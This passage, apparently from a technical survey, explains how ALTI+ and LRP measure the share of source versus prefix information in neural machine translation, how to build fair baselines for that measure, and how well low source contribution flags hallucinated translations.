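Suppose the start marker contributes 0.1 to the self-attention output, "Look" 0.3 and "around" 0.6. Their contributions to the layer's output are then 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3. Together with 0.375 for "dich" and 0.125 for "um", they sum to 1. Repeating this at every position gives two matrices for layer $l$, with one row per position in the translation. $C^{l}_{\text{src}}$ holds the contributions of the encoder's vectors, and $C^{l}_{\text{pre}}$ holds those of the vectors at the prefix positions.

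### Aggregating through the encoder and decoder

Every encoder layer mixes information between source tokens, so the encoder's vector for "dich" also contains information from the other tokens. ALTI+ accounts for this by multiplying the contribution matrices of the encoder's layers, from the last layer to the first. Each row of the product $E$ gives the share of one encoder vector that came from each input token. In Ferrando and colleagues' six-layer German–English network, on average 41% of each final encoder vector came from the token at the same position. In M2M, a multilingual network with 12 encoder layers, the average was about 47%.

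The decoder requires a recursion because its vectors already contain source information from the layers below. Let $R^l$ hold the contributions of the source tokens to each decoder position after layer $l$. The algorithm is

$$R^{1}=C^{1}_{\text{src}}\,E,\qquad R^{l}=C^{l}_{\text{pre}}\,R^{l-1}+C^{l}_{\text{src}}\,E\quad\text{for } l=2,\dots,L$$

The first term in the recursion is the source information that the prefix vectors carry up from the layer below, and the second is what arrives through the current layer's cross-attention. For the prefix tokens, only the paths that never leave the decoder count:

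$$R_{\text{pre}}=C^{L}_{\text{pre}}\,C^{L-1}_{\text{pre}}\cdots C^{1}_{\text{pre}}$$

The source and prefix contributions in every row should sum to 1, which is a simple test of an implementation. The rows of $E$ also sum to 1, so the encoder affects only how the source's share is divided among its tokens. Anyone who needs only the total source contribution can skip the encoder, as with LRP.

A two-layer example shows how the total builds up. Suppose that every position has a source contribution of 0.4 in the first layer and 0.3 in the second. After the first layer the total is 0.4. The second layer takes 0.7 of its output from prefix vectors that are already 40% source, and 0.3 from cross-attention, so the total is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58. In general, if $a_l$ is the source contribution that all positions share in layer $l$, the total is

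$$1-\prod_{l=1}^{L}(1-a_l)$$

The total therefore grows with depth. A constant contribution of 0.1 per layer (again an illustration) gives a total of 0.47 over 6 layers and 0.72 over 12. A deeper network can have a higher total even if the source contributes no more to each layer, so raw totals can't be compared between networks of different depths.

Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024) appear to overlook this in *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*. They found that the ALTI+ total settled at about 65% in a trained text translation network and in a speech translation network with a pretrained encoder. To reproduce that proportion in a network without pretraining, they weighted the attention output by 0.65 and the residual by 0.35 in every cross-attention block. But if each layer's source contribution were 0.65, six layers would bring the total to 0.998. A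 total of 0.65 needs only about 0.16 per layer. The change raised the BLEU score for English–German from 20.4 to 22.2, nearly the 22.4 of the pretrained network, but this does not show that 0.65 is the right weight for a single layer.

Multiplying the matrices also assumes that if 60% of a vector comes from the source, so does 60% of whatever a later layer takes from it. This assumption is hard to check, and it would fail if the later layer's learned matrices picked out the components that carry prefix information and discarded the rest. LRP can detect this because it tracks individual neurons rather than whole vectors, as ALTI+ does.

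### What agreement with word alignments shows

The main test of ALTI+ on translation compares its cross-attention scores with human word alignments. Ferrando and colleagues trained their German–English network from five random seeds. They linked each target word to the source word with the highest score in the fifth of six layers, where alignments tend to be clearest. They then compared these links with human ones for 508 sentence pairs using alignment error rate, which is 0 when the links match perfectly and rises towards 100 as they diverge.

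In an earlier paper, *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) used the same data and a network of the same design, so their results help to interpret the score. They tried ignoring the attention on the full stop and the end-of-sentence token. They also report the error of GIZA++, a conventional statistical aligner.

| Method | Alignment error rate |
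|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Length of the weighted vectors | 41.4 |
| Attention weights, ignoring the final tokens | 39.3 |
| ALTI+ cross-attention scores | 38.8 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 |

ALTI+ clearly improves on raw attention weights, but it barely improves on attention weights with two tokens masked. The latter difference, 0.5, is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds, which is 1.3 for ALTI+ and 1.5 for the masked weights. Much of the gain over raw weights probably comes from assigning a small contribution to the end-of-sentence token. The advantage is much larger in M2M, where Ferrando and colleagues measured an error of 96.4 for attention weights and 36.4 for the distance-based scores.

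Alignment error depends only on which source token ranks highest, so it doesn't test the source contribution itself. Dividing every source score by ten and adding the difference to the residual would leave the error unchanged. A method could therefore match the human links perfectly and still get the balance between source and prefix badly wrong.

Good alignments don't prove that a method accounts for the source tokens faithfully either. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with human intuition, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model did. It notes that word alignments only approximate how a network translates. In an example from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, a network had to continue a translation of "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" that began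 "ladies and". A human aligner would link the next word, "gentlemen", to the German phrase. But when Ferrando and Costa-jussà added small amounts of noise to the source and the prefix in turn, they found that the prefix had a large influence on "gentlemen", much of it apparently from "ladies". A faithful method should therefore attribute little of this prediction to the source, and any link it draws to a German word describes only a small part of the prediction.

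The human links were also made for the words of the reference translation, but the network may have ranked a different word first at a given step. The test then compares an explanation of the network's word with the correct alignment of the reference word.

More direct tests of faithfulness exist for classifiers. Ferrando and colleagues found that deleting the words ALTI ranked highest lowered a classifier's confidence by 58% more, on average, than deleting those picked by integrated gradients, the best of the gradient methods. ALTI's rankings also varied less than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) found less favourable results for ALTI in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. They blanked out a sentence's words one at a time and recorded how far BERT's probability for the correct word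 form fell. ALTI's scores had a rank correlation with these falls of 0.17 before fine-tuning and 0.19 after. Their own method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. Its correlations were 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after.

Each group found its own method to be the most faithful, and neither tested an encoder-decoder network. Nourbakhsh and colleagues evaluated attribution methods on translation by feeding each method's scores to a second network and measuring how much its translations improved. Attention weights and Value Zeroing were among the most helpful, but the methods they list do not include ALTI+ or LRP.

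### The end-of-sentence token as a way to skip the source

Cross-attention weights must sum to 1, so a decoder cannot attend to nothing when the next word follows from the prefix alone. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that their networks had learned to attend to the end-of-sentence token instead. The attention weight multiplies a token's value vector, and this token's vector had almost zero length, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the output and the residual makes up nearly all of it. In one of five networks trained from different seeds, the full stop had this role, so it is worth checking the lengths of the value vectors in a new network before assuming which token has it.

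Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that 49.1% of adpositions (such as "by" and "for") and 33.9% of particles put more than half of their attention on the final tokens, compared with only 6.8% of numerals and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. These differences make sense, since an English preposition can often be predicted from the verb before it, as "for" follows "thanking", whereas a number has to come from the source. In Guerreiro and colleagues' data, attention on the end-of-sentence token mostly accompanied correct translations, perhaps because ordinary function words trigger it.

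ALTI+ also measures the residual's contribution to cross-attention. Ferrando and colleagues found that this contribution correlated strongly with the attention on the end-of-sentence token in almost every layer, especially the last ones. They conclude that the network uses the final tokens to skip the source.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it follows from the arithmetic. If a token's value vector is close to zero, moving attention to it shrinks the source part of the sum, and any measure sensitive to vector size will then give the residual a larger share. The correlation confirms that ALTI+ registers this effect, which would not be visible from attention weights alone. The noise experiment, which does not use ALTI+, supports the interpretation better. In the example Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined, the words with a weak cross-attention output also depended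 most on the prefix. The skipping is only partial. When they ignored the final tokens, the remaining attention still pointed to relevant source words often enough to lower the alignment error by 8.4 points.

LRP seems to show the opposite. Voita and colleagues found that, in an English–French network, the end-of-sentence token influenced the translation much more than any other source token. They suggest that it may help the network track the distance to the end of the sentence. Two differences in the calculations may explain much of the conflict. Voita and colleagues divided each source token's relevance by the total for the source at that step, so a token can score high even when the whole source contributes very little. Their rules also pass relevance through the attention weights, so the end-of-sentence token can receive relevance for attracting attention, while ALTI+ counts only the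 vector it adds. Claims about individual source tokens should therefore be accompanied by the name of the method, particularly when they concern the end-of-sentence token.

### What ALTI+ leaves out

After its attention blocks, every Transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. It cannot move information between positions, but it can amplify or erase what a vector already contains. ALTI+ skips this block, so if half of a vector comes from the source after cross-attention and the feed-forward block removes that half, ALTI+ still counts the vector as half source in the next layer.

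Mohebbi and colleagues make this objection to ALTI and point out that feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters in an encoder layer. The ALTI paper reports that including the normalization after the feed-forward block made a negligible difference on classifiers, but this result does not cover the block itself. Ferrando and colleagues later showed that feed-forward blocks in language models affect the choice of word. In a sentence such as "William described this", one neuron consistently raised the score of "movie" relative to "movies". ALTI+ cannot attribute this effect to either the source or the prefix.

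The omission can be avoided. The obstacle is the activation function, a nonlinear step in the middle of the block. *DecompX* (2023) replaces it with a multiplication that gives the same result for the actual input. For example, if the function turns a neuron's value of 2 into 1.9, each token's part of that value is multiplied by 0.95, and the parts add up to 1.9. The same step could in principle extend ALTI+, which would then also have the weakness of treating a nonlinear function as a fixed factor.

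ALTI+ also stops at the decoder's final vector, before the network converts it into scores for the words in its vocabulary. It therefore gives the same contributions for "you", "yourself" and every other candidate at a given step. If the source determined the meaning but the prefix determined the choice between the two forms, ALTI+ could not show this.

A successor, ALTI-Logit, explains the score, or logit, of a chosen word. Ferrando and colleagues multiply each transformed vector by the output weights for that word to find how much the vector raises or lowers the logit. They then use ALTI to trace these amounts back to the input tokens. Applying the first step to cross-attention lowered the alignment error from 38.8 to 26.0 in the German–English network and from 36.4 to 27.3 in M2M, partly because this step can explain the reference word even when the network ranks another word first.

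However, ALTI-Logit does not directly replace ALTI+ for measuring source contribution. Its amounts can be negative, and it attributes part of the logit to the feed-forward blocks, so the amounts for source and prefix do not add up to the full logit. Turning them into a share between 0 and 1 would need a rule for negative amounts and for the part assigned to neither source nor prefix.

### Choosing between ALTI+ and LRP

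The two methods differ in what they explain and in how they calculate it. The LRP column describes the version by Voita and colleagues.

| | ALTI+ | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The decoder's final vector | The logit of the top-ranked token |
| What it follows through the network | Whole token vectors | Individual neurons |
| Attention weights | Constant | Receive relevance |
| Feed-forward blocks | Left out | Included |
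| Source contribution at the first step | Usually below 1 | 1 by definition |
| Passes for a translation of 23 tokens | 1 forward | 1 forward, 22 backward |

ALTI+ and LRP take similar amounts of computation for one prediction. Arras and colleagues count two forward passes for ALTI-Logit and one forward and one backward pass for LRP. For a whole translation, ALTI+ takes less computation than LRP because a single forward pass supplies the vectors it needs at every position. ALTI+ also has to calculate distances. With 20 source tokens and a 23-token translation, it compares about 760 vectors with their outputs in each decoder layer. The arithmetic is simple but takes memory, and the number of vectors grows with the product of the two lengths. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ over LRP for detecting hallucinations because it takes less computation.

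The treatment of the start marker affects the average source contribution over a translation. ALTI+ counts the marker as part of the prefix, so the marker can receive part of the contribution before the network has written a word. Voita and colleagues, who use LRP, leave the marker out, so their first source contribution is always 1. Suppose both methods give 0.6 at every later step and ALTI+ also gives 0.6 at the first. For the five tokens of "Look around you.", counting the full stop and the end marker, the average is 0.6 with ALTI+ and 0.68 with LRP. For 23 tokens, the LRP average is only 0.62. Leaving the first token out of both averages removes this difference.

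ALTI+ also avoids LRP's decision about which logit to explain, but only because its result has nothing to do with any particular word.

No test has shown which method divides source and prefix more accurately. The closest comparison is the verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues, which also included ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on the small GPT-2 model, higher than both LRP variants, but only 0.62 on Llama-3.2-1B, well below AttnLRP. Neither model has a separate encoder.

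ALTI+ and LRP agree on at least one broad trend. In a later study with LRP, Voita, Sennrich and Titov found that source contribution first falls during training, then rises quickly and levels off. Alastruey and colleagues trained a text translation network to check whether ALTI+ would show the same three stages, and it did. This agreement supports conclusions about the direction of a change, but it does not mean that 0.65 from one method equals 0.65 from the other.

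ALTI+ is the practical choice for scoring many translations from one network. LRP is better for explaining a particular predicted token, or when the feed-forward blocks may matter, although its results depend on rules that are still disputed. If a conclusion rests on a small difference in ALTI+ scores, LRP is worth running on a few hundred of the same sentences to check whether the difference has the same sign.

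## What normal source contribution looks like

Ordinary translations can have very different source contributions, even when measured the same way. Alastruey and colleagues used ALTI+ and found an average of about 0.65 for an English–German text network. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues found an average of 0.39 for NLLB, a multilingual network with 3.3 billion parameters, in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022). They had it translate 472,991 English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent.", into 164 languages.

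Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for insults and obscenities that the network had added. They treated a source contribution below 0.40 as a sign that a word was probably hallucinated, because added toxicity was unusually common in that range. However, about 45% of the non-toxic words that translated a description such as "disabled" also fell below 0.40. The same threshold would flag far fewer words in the English–German network, where the average is 0.65. Raw values therefore need to be compared with a fair baseline, which has to account for several things that change source contribution even when a translation is correct.

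### Position and length

Voita and colleagues measured how source contribution changes during a translation. They trained a standard Transformer on 1 million English–French sentence pairs from the public WMT14 collection. They then applied LRP to 1,000 pairs that all had 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so they could average the results at each position. Source contribution fell as the translation went on, then dropped sharply at the end marker. Sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens showed the same patterns.

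Their explanation is that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source tokens to use next, while the network has more text to keep fluent. This is plausible, but some decline would appear even if every token were assigned an equal share, regardless of what the network does. With 20 source tokens, the source's share would be 20/21, or 0.95, at the second step, when the prefix has one token, and 20/42, or 0.48, at the 23rd step, when the prefix has 22. A gradual fall is therefore weak evidence about how the network works. The drop at the end marker is more informative, because the prefix grows by only one token at that step.

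Voita and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the source contributions, which is low when a few source tokens account for most of the total and high when many tokens share it. Entropy rose over the first two-thirds of the translation and then fell, but it was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end marker. The decision to stop seems to depend on the whole sentence.

Position matters even if you only need one number per translation. Suppose that source contribution is 0.75 at the second token, falls by 0.01 with each later token, and drops to 0.40 at the end marker. Leaving out the first token, a 10-token translation averages 0.68 and a 30-token translation averages 0.61, although both follow the same pattern. The difference remains if the end marker is also left out, with averages of 0.715 and 0.615. If the curve instead stretches to fit the length of the sentence, the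 averages will be much closer. Plotting the curve for two or three lengths is an easy way to find out which is true of a given network.

### Human, machine-written and random prefixes

Researchers can measure source contribution while the network continues either its own translation or a human one. Voita and colleagues compared the two and found that when the network continued its own translation, source contribution was higher and concentrated on fewer source tokens. They suggest that machine translations are easier to continue, since earlier studies had found that they have fewer rare words, simpler syntax and less reordering than human translations.

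This makes human reference translations a poor baseline for the network's output. A typical output would look more dependent on the source than the baseline, and a moderately bad one could look normal. The baseline should be the network's own translations, produced with the same beam search settings.

Voita and colleagues then gave the network random prefixes by shuffling the target sentences, so that each source was paired with an unrelated French sentence. Source contribution dropped substantially at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. The entropy of the source contributions was high and roughly constant, so the contributions were not concentrated on particular source words either. Voita and colleagues describe this as the network falling into hallucination mode.

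The experiment shows that source contribution responds strongly to a prefix that doesn't fit the source, but not that one wrong word ruins the rest of a translation. At the tenth position, for example, the network had nine random tokens in front of it, not one random token followed by eight of its own, so it had no chance to recover. A study of language models that Voita and colleagues cite found that such models can recover from distorted text. The network also didn't write any translations in this test, so there were none to check for hallucinations. Random prefixes are more useful as a control. If source contribution doesn't fall when the prefixes are shuffled, the implementation probably contains a mistake.

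### Training data and training objective

Two networks with the same architecture can have different normal source contributions if they were trained differently. Voita and colleagues trained the same Transformer on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million English–French sentence pairs. With more data, the source contribution was generally higher and concentrated on fewer source tokens. The pattern was the same whether the prefix was written by a human or generated by the network.

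Tourni and Wijaya also used LRP but found something closer to the opposite. They report high source contributions for networks trained on less parallel data, which they attribute to the lack of supervision. But before any translation training, they had trained the encoder and decoder as language models on text in each language, including 5 million sentences each of English and French. They therefore varied only the last part of their networks' training data, whereas Voita and colleagues varied nearly all of it. Tourni and Wijaya's English–French network reached 31.1 BLEU with only 22,000 sentence pairs, compared with 41.8 with 23 million. A pretrained encoder may supply usable information about the source from the start of translation training, which would weaken the link between parallel data and source contribution.

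Tourni and Wijaya also tested back-translation, in which a network translates ordinary text and then trains on the resulting pairs. Compared with training on parallel data alone, back-translation slightly raised source contribution for English paired with French or Kazakh but lowered it for English paired with Gujarati. The Gujarati result is hard to interpret because none of those networks reached 3 BLEU. In the paper's examples, the Gujarati-to-English networks mostly copied the Gujarati. Copying can depend heavily on the source, so high source contribution in such a network is not evidence of good translation.

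The training objective also affects source contribution. Voita and colleagues tested Wang and Sennrich's suspicion that Minimum Risk Training makes a network rely less on its prefix. They also tried word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens on either the source or the target side with random ones during training.

| Change to training | Source contribution, network's own prefixes | Source contribution, random prefixes |
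|---|---|---|
| Minimum Risk Training | Higher | Highest of all the networks |
| Word dropout on the target side | Higher | Higher |
| Word dropout on the source side | Little change | Lower |

These results support Wang and Sennrich's suspicion. Noise in the prefix during training makes the prefix less reliable, so the network uses the source more. Noise in the source makes the network use the source less when the prefix is random. Minimum Risk Training was also the only change that concentrated the contributions on fewer source tokens when the network used its own prefixes, while both kinds of word dropout spread them out.

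Wang and Sennrich measured hallucination rates in German–English networks, and Voita and colleagues measured source contribution in English–French ones. Neither study measured both in the same networks, so the evidence that Minimum Risk Training reduces hallucination by raising source contribution is suggestive at best. Baseline values for source contribution no longer apply after any retraining or fine-tuning.

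### How source use develops during training

Voita and colleagues found that as the English–French network trained on 1 million sentence pairs, source contribution first fell, then rose, and then changed direction again but moved very little. After about 20,000 batches, the contributions were already close to those of the finished network.

*Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) repeats the measurement for English–Russian and English–German and examines the networks' output at each training stage. While source contribution was falling, the output consisted of common target-language words and phrases. During the first 500 training steps, every token the English–Russian network produced was among the 10 most frequent. *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT* (Voita, 2021) illustrates the sequence with the sentence "six months of construction works,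 that's brutal". The English–German network repeated the most frequent token, then produced frequent pairs and triples of tokens, and then combined common phrases before producing any words related to the source.

While source contribution was rising, translation quality improved quickly and the output came close to a word-by-word translation. The English–Russian network already had a good BLEU score after 20,000 steps, a quarter of the training. Between 40,000 and 80,000 steps, BLEU rose by only 0.4 and the contributions hardly changed, but the word order became less like English and more natural in Russian. Two late checkpoints of one network will therefore probably have similar source-contribution baselines, but an early checkpoint may have a different one.

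Voita, Sennrich and Titov interpret the initial fall as the network learning to model the target language before it learns to use the source. Alastruey and colleagues propose a different cause based on direct speech translation, in which a network translates recorded speech without first transcribing it. They trained three English–German networks on the same collection and measured source contribution with ALTI+, every 100 updates at first and every 1,000 later.

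| Network | Initial fall in source contribution? | Updates until stable | Stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | Yes | About 6,000 | About 0.65 |
| Speech translation, encoder pretrained on speech recognition | No | About 6,000 | About 0.65 |
| Speech translation from scratch | Yes | About 30,000 | Lower |

The pretrained speech network's decoder started from random values and still had to learn German, yet source contribution rose from the start. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that the initial fall is not a necessary part of learning the target language. They think that a network bypasses its encoder until the encoder produces something useful, which takes longer with speech because the encoder has to learn to process both sound and meaning. In their view, the network trained from scratch has settled into relying on its prefix by the time its encoder becomes useful. The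 comparison of the two speech networks supports the bypassing explanation well. The claim that the network settles into relying on its prefix is more speculative, since its final source contribution might be lower only because its encoder never became as good.

Alastruey and colleagues tried to fix the problem by normalizing the attention output and the residual in cross-attention to the same size and giving the attention output a larger weight. This raised BLEU for the speech network without pretraining from 26.3 to 27.2 for English–Spanish and from 30.9 to 32.4 for English–French, about as much as pretraining did. It made no difference to the text network or the pretrained speech network, as one would expect if they already used the source adequately. But for English–German, normalization with equal weights accounted for 1.2 of the 1.8 points gained. The paper does not report source contribution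 for the modified networks, so the improvement may not have come from greater use of the source.

The same experiments also show that average source contribution is a poor indicator of translation quality. The text network scored 31.6 BLEU and the pretrained speech network 21.8, but both averages settled at about 0.65.

### Translation direction

Even within one network, normal source contribution can depend on the language pair and the direction of translation. Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to the multilingual network M2M, using FLORES-101, a test set with the same sentences in 101 languages. They paired English with French and Spanish, each with more than 100 million sentence pairs available for training, and with Zulu and Xhosa, each with less than 1 million. Source contribution was much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. The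 results for the French and Spanish pairs were similar to each other.

Ferrando and colleagues measured that difference. They also conjecture that Zulu or Xhosa text in the prefix disturbs the network, much like the unknown-word token they had used to induce hallucinations. The network would then tend to ignore the source, whereas with an English prefix it would keep using it. They did not test this, and write that it needs further research.

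Tokenization might also explain part of the measured difference. Zulu and Xhosa build long words out of many parts, and a tokenizer trained on little text in either language may cut them into many pieces. When M2M translates into Zulu, this lengthens the prefix and produces more tokens inside words, which often depend on the preceding pieces. When it translates from Zulu, the source has more tokens instead. Suppose a sentence has 25 tokens in English and 40 in Zulu. If every token contributed equally, the source's share at the last step would be 25/64, or 0.39, when translating into Zulu and 40/64, or 0.63, when translating into English. ALTI+ doesn't divide contributions equally, but its total for the source can change with the number of source tokens.

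Measuring source contribution only at the first token of each word would reduce the effect of extra word pieces, though not of sentence length. A second test would measure it only on translations that Zulu speakers judge correct. If source contribution were as low in these translations as in the rest, low values would be normal for this translation direction, not a sign that the network was relying too little on the source.

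Costa-jussà and colleagues give another reason not to compare languages directly. In 84% of the languages with toxic translations, the median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations of the descriptions. But across languages, average source contribution had almost no correlation with the rate of toxicity (0.02), so languages with a low average did not tend to have more of these errors. Their toxicity word lists may be stricter for some languages than others, which would hide a real relationship.

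Multilingual networks are more complicated because they also use language tags, special tokens that identify a language. In the examples from NLLB, one tag opens the English source and another opens the translation, so the second is part of the prefix. Ferrando and colleagues found that the tags in M2M contributed almost uniformly to every token, except for proper names such as "Mr. Williams" and words borrowed from English such as "hobby". They suggest that the network needs the tag less for words that appear in several languages.

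A language tag in the prefix can lower source contribution even when the network relies no more on the words it has already generated. For example, if the tag always contributed 0.10, source contribution could never exceed 0.90. A network for a single language pair doesn't need a tag, so its values would not include this effect. Anyone comparing settings should say whether each tag counts as source or prefix, or leave the tags out and rescale the remaining contributions to sum to 1.

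### Kind of word

Words that are predictable from the preceding text tend to have low source contributions. In a Spanish–English example from Ferrando and colleagues, "into" depended on "introducing", and "Williams" on "Mr.". The last pieces of a word often have low source contributions too, because the earlier pieces may leave only one plausible ending.

Rare names are an exception. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked at "Burtone", which their tokenizer had split into "bur", "t" and "one". When predicting the later pieces, the network used the earlier ones but still relied heavily on the source, presumably because it could not have completed such an unusual name from its beginning alone. A rule that kept only the first piece of each word would therefore discard some tokens that depend heavily on the source.

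A low source contribution also doesn't mean the network didn't need the source. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) draws the usual distinction between function words, such as articles and prepositions, which rely more on the prefix, and content words, which rely more on the source. When the researchers set the attention to zero, cutting off the source information it normally supplies, the network kept none of its content words and only 9% of its function words, all of them commas. Most function words need at least some information about the source, if only to establish what the sentence is about.

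Average source contribution can differ only slightly between broad groups of words. In the NLLB data, Costa-jussà and colleagues found an average of 0.407 for words that translated the descriptions and 0.390 for all words. Individual words vary much more. Examples in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced NLLB, range from 0.20 for a vulgar word in a translation from Quechua to 0.77 for "Nazis" in an accurate translation. A single low value is weak evidence of a problem, particularly for a preposition or the end of a word. An average over the whole translation is steadier, but it can hide a short hallucinated phrase in an otherwise good sentence.

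### Building a baseline

A fair comparison uses one network, one method, one translation direction, and similar positions and lengths. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the checkpoint, the tokenizer, the beam search settings and the exact version of LRP or ALTI+. Changing the network's depth, for instance, can change the total by itself.
2. Translate a few thousand ordinary sentences in the direction of interest, taken from the same kind of text as the sentences to be checked. Measure source contribution on the network's own translations.
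3. Leave out the first token and the end marker, and decide how to treat language tags. Average the remaining values for each translation.
4. Group the baseline translations by source and target length. To score individual tokens instead, group them by position as well and, if possible, separate the beginnings of words from later pieces.
5. Convert each new value to a percentile within its group.
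6. Repeat the measurement with shuffled prefixes. Most values should fall well below the baseline.

If a group contains $n$ baseline values $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the percentile of a new value $r$ is

$$p(r)=\frac{100}{n}\,\#\{i: r_i<r\}$$

where $\#$ counts the baseline values below $r$. Three translations with invented values illustrate the conversion:

| Direction | Length in tokens | Source contribution | Median of its group | Percentile |
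|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 22 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 2 |
| English–French | 45 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 25 |
| English–Zulu | 24 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 38 |

The Zulu translation has the lowest raw source contribution, but its value is normal for its group. The two French translations have the same raw value, but only the shorter one is unusual for its group.

Estimating a low percentile accurately requires a large group of translations. With 200 baseline translations, the 2nd percentile depends on the lowest four and has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 2,000, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Wide length bands are therefore better than narrow ones with only a few dozen translations each.

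The baseline can contain a few hallucinations. If 1% of its translations are hallucinations, which is within the range that earlier studies found for text in the training domain, the percentiles will shift by one point at most. But about a third of Wang and Sennrich's translations of unfamiliar text were hallucinations, and a baseline built from such text would make hallucinations look normal. Before using one, someone should check a sample by hand or remove suspect translations with a method that doesn't use source contribution. Filtering by source contribution would remove the low end of the distribution and make ordinary translations look suspicious.

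About 2% of ordinary translations will always fall below the 2nd percentile, however good the network is. If a network makes little use of the source in nearly all its translations into Zulu, low source contribution will look normal against a Zulu baseline. Percentiles can identify unusual translations within a language direction, but judging whether the direction as a whole is sound requires bilingual readers to check a random sample.

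## Flagging hallucinated translations by low source contribution

Dale and colleagues were the first to test whether low source contribution reveals hallucinations that a network produced in ordinary use. Earlier tests of LRP and ALTI+ had relied on random or disturbed prefixes. Their detector has three steps:

1. Give the source and the finished translation to the network that wrote it, and compute the ALTI+ contributions.
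2. For each target token, add up the contributions of all source tokens. Average these totals over the target tokens.
3. Flag the translation if the average is below a threshold.

As a formula, the score is

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{J}c_{t,i},\qquad\text{flag if } s(x,y)<\tau$$

where $c_{t,i}$ is the contribution of source token $i$ to target token $t$, $J$ and $T$ are the numbers of source and target tokens, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the five tokens of "Look around you." had source contributions of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.35, the translation would score 0.55.

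A working system needs a threshold for flagging translations, even though comparing detectors by ROC AUC does not. Guerreiro and colleagues set the threshold for their detectors so that about 0.4% of clean translations from the training domain would be flagged. Using a sample of 10,000 translations gave almost the same results as using all 1.3 million. The same method works for source contribution, although with a sample of that size the threshold depends on only the 40 lowest values.

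### Results on German–English

Dale and colleagues tested the detector on the 3,415 labelled German–English translations, of which they count 323 as hallucinations. The standard baseline is Seq-Logprob, the log-probability that the network assigns to its own translation, divided by the number of tokens. Seq-Logprob and ALTI+ are both internal detectors, meaning they use only the translation network.

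External detectors use a model other than the translation model. LaBSE and LASER encode sentences from many languages as vectors, and the detector measures the cosine similarity between the source's vector and the translation's. XNLI, a model of logical inference, estimates the probability that the source entails the translation and the probability that the translation entails the source, and the detector multiplies the two. COMET-QE predicts a human quality rating. The table also includes COMET and chrF, which compare the translation with a human reference and so can't be used on new text.

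| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall | AUC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| COMET (with reference) | 0.834 | 19.2% | 0.877 | 12.6% |
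| chrF (with reference) | 0.754 | 14.4% | 0.896 | 16.6% |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ is more than twice as precise as Seq-Logprob and about as good as the best external detectors. It also does much better than the two metrics that use a reference translation. This is good evidence that the network uses the source less when it produces a hallucination like "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

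But the evidence comes from fewer distinct cases than it seems. Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 different outputs among the 118 fully detached translations, because the network produced the same stock sentences for many different sources. A stock sentence that has a low source contribution for one source will probably have a low one for others too.

ALTI+ loses nearly all of its advantage when all hallucinations are counted. Its AUC is slightly higher than Seq-Logprob's, but its precision is lower, and at 12.5% is not far above the 9.5% that random flagging would achieve. To catch 291 of the 323 hallucinations, ALTI+ would have to flag about 2,300 translations, or 68% of the data, while LaBSE would have to flag about 1,100.

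### Why the average misses partial hallucinations

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, scored the same data separately for each type of hallucination. In their results, ALTI+ is weak at detecting the two types that can keep part of the source's content.

| Detector | AUC, fully detached | AUC, strongly detached | AUC, oscillatory |
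|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 0.982 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| LaBSE | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

To catch 90% of the strongly detached hallucinations, ALTI+ would also have to flag 89% of the other translations, which is about as good as flagging 90% of all translations at random.

Dale and colleagues suggest that the averaging is responsible. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a source contribution of 0.60 and hallucinated ones 0.40. A fully detached translation then averages 0.40, but one with a quarter of its tokens hallucinated averages 0.55. Suppose also that the averages of ordinary translations are normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The fully detached translation is five standard deviations below the mean, so it stands out clearly. The partly hallucinated one is only 1.25 below, and about one ordinary translation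 in ten would score lower.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Seq-Logprob also averages over tokens and does better on strongly detached hallucinations. One possible reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, whereas a source contribution can't fall below 0. A single token to which the network gives a very low probability can therefore pull the Seq-Logprob average down a long way.

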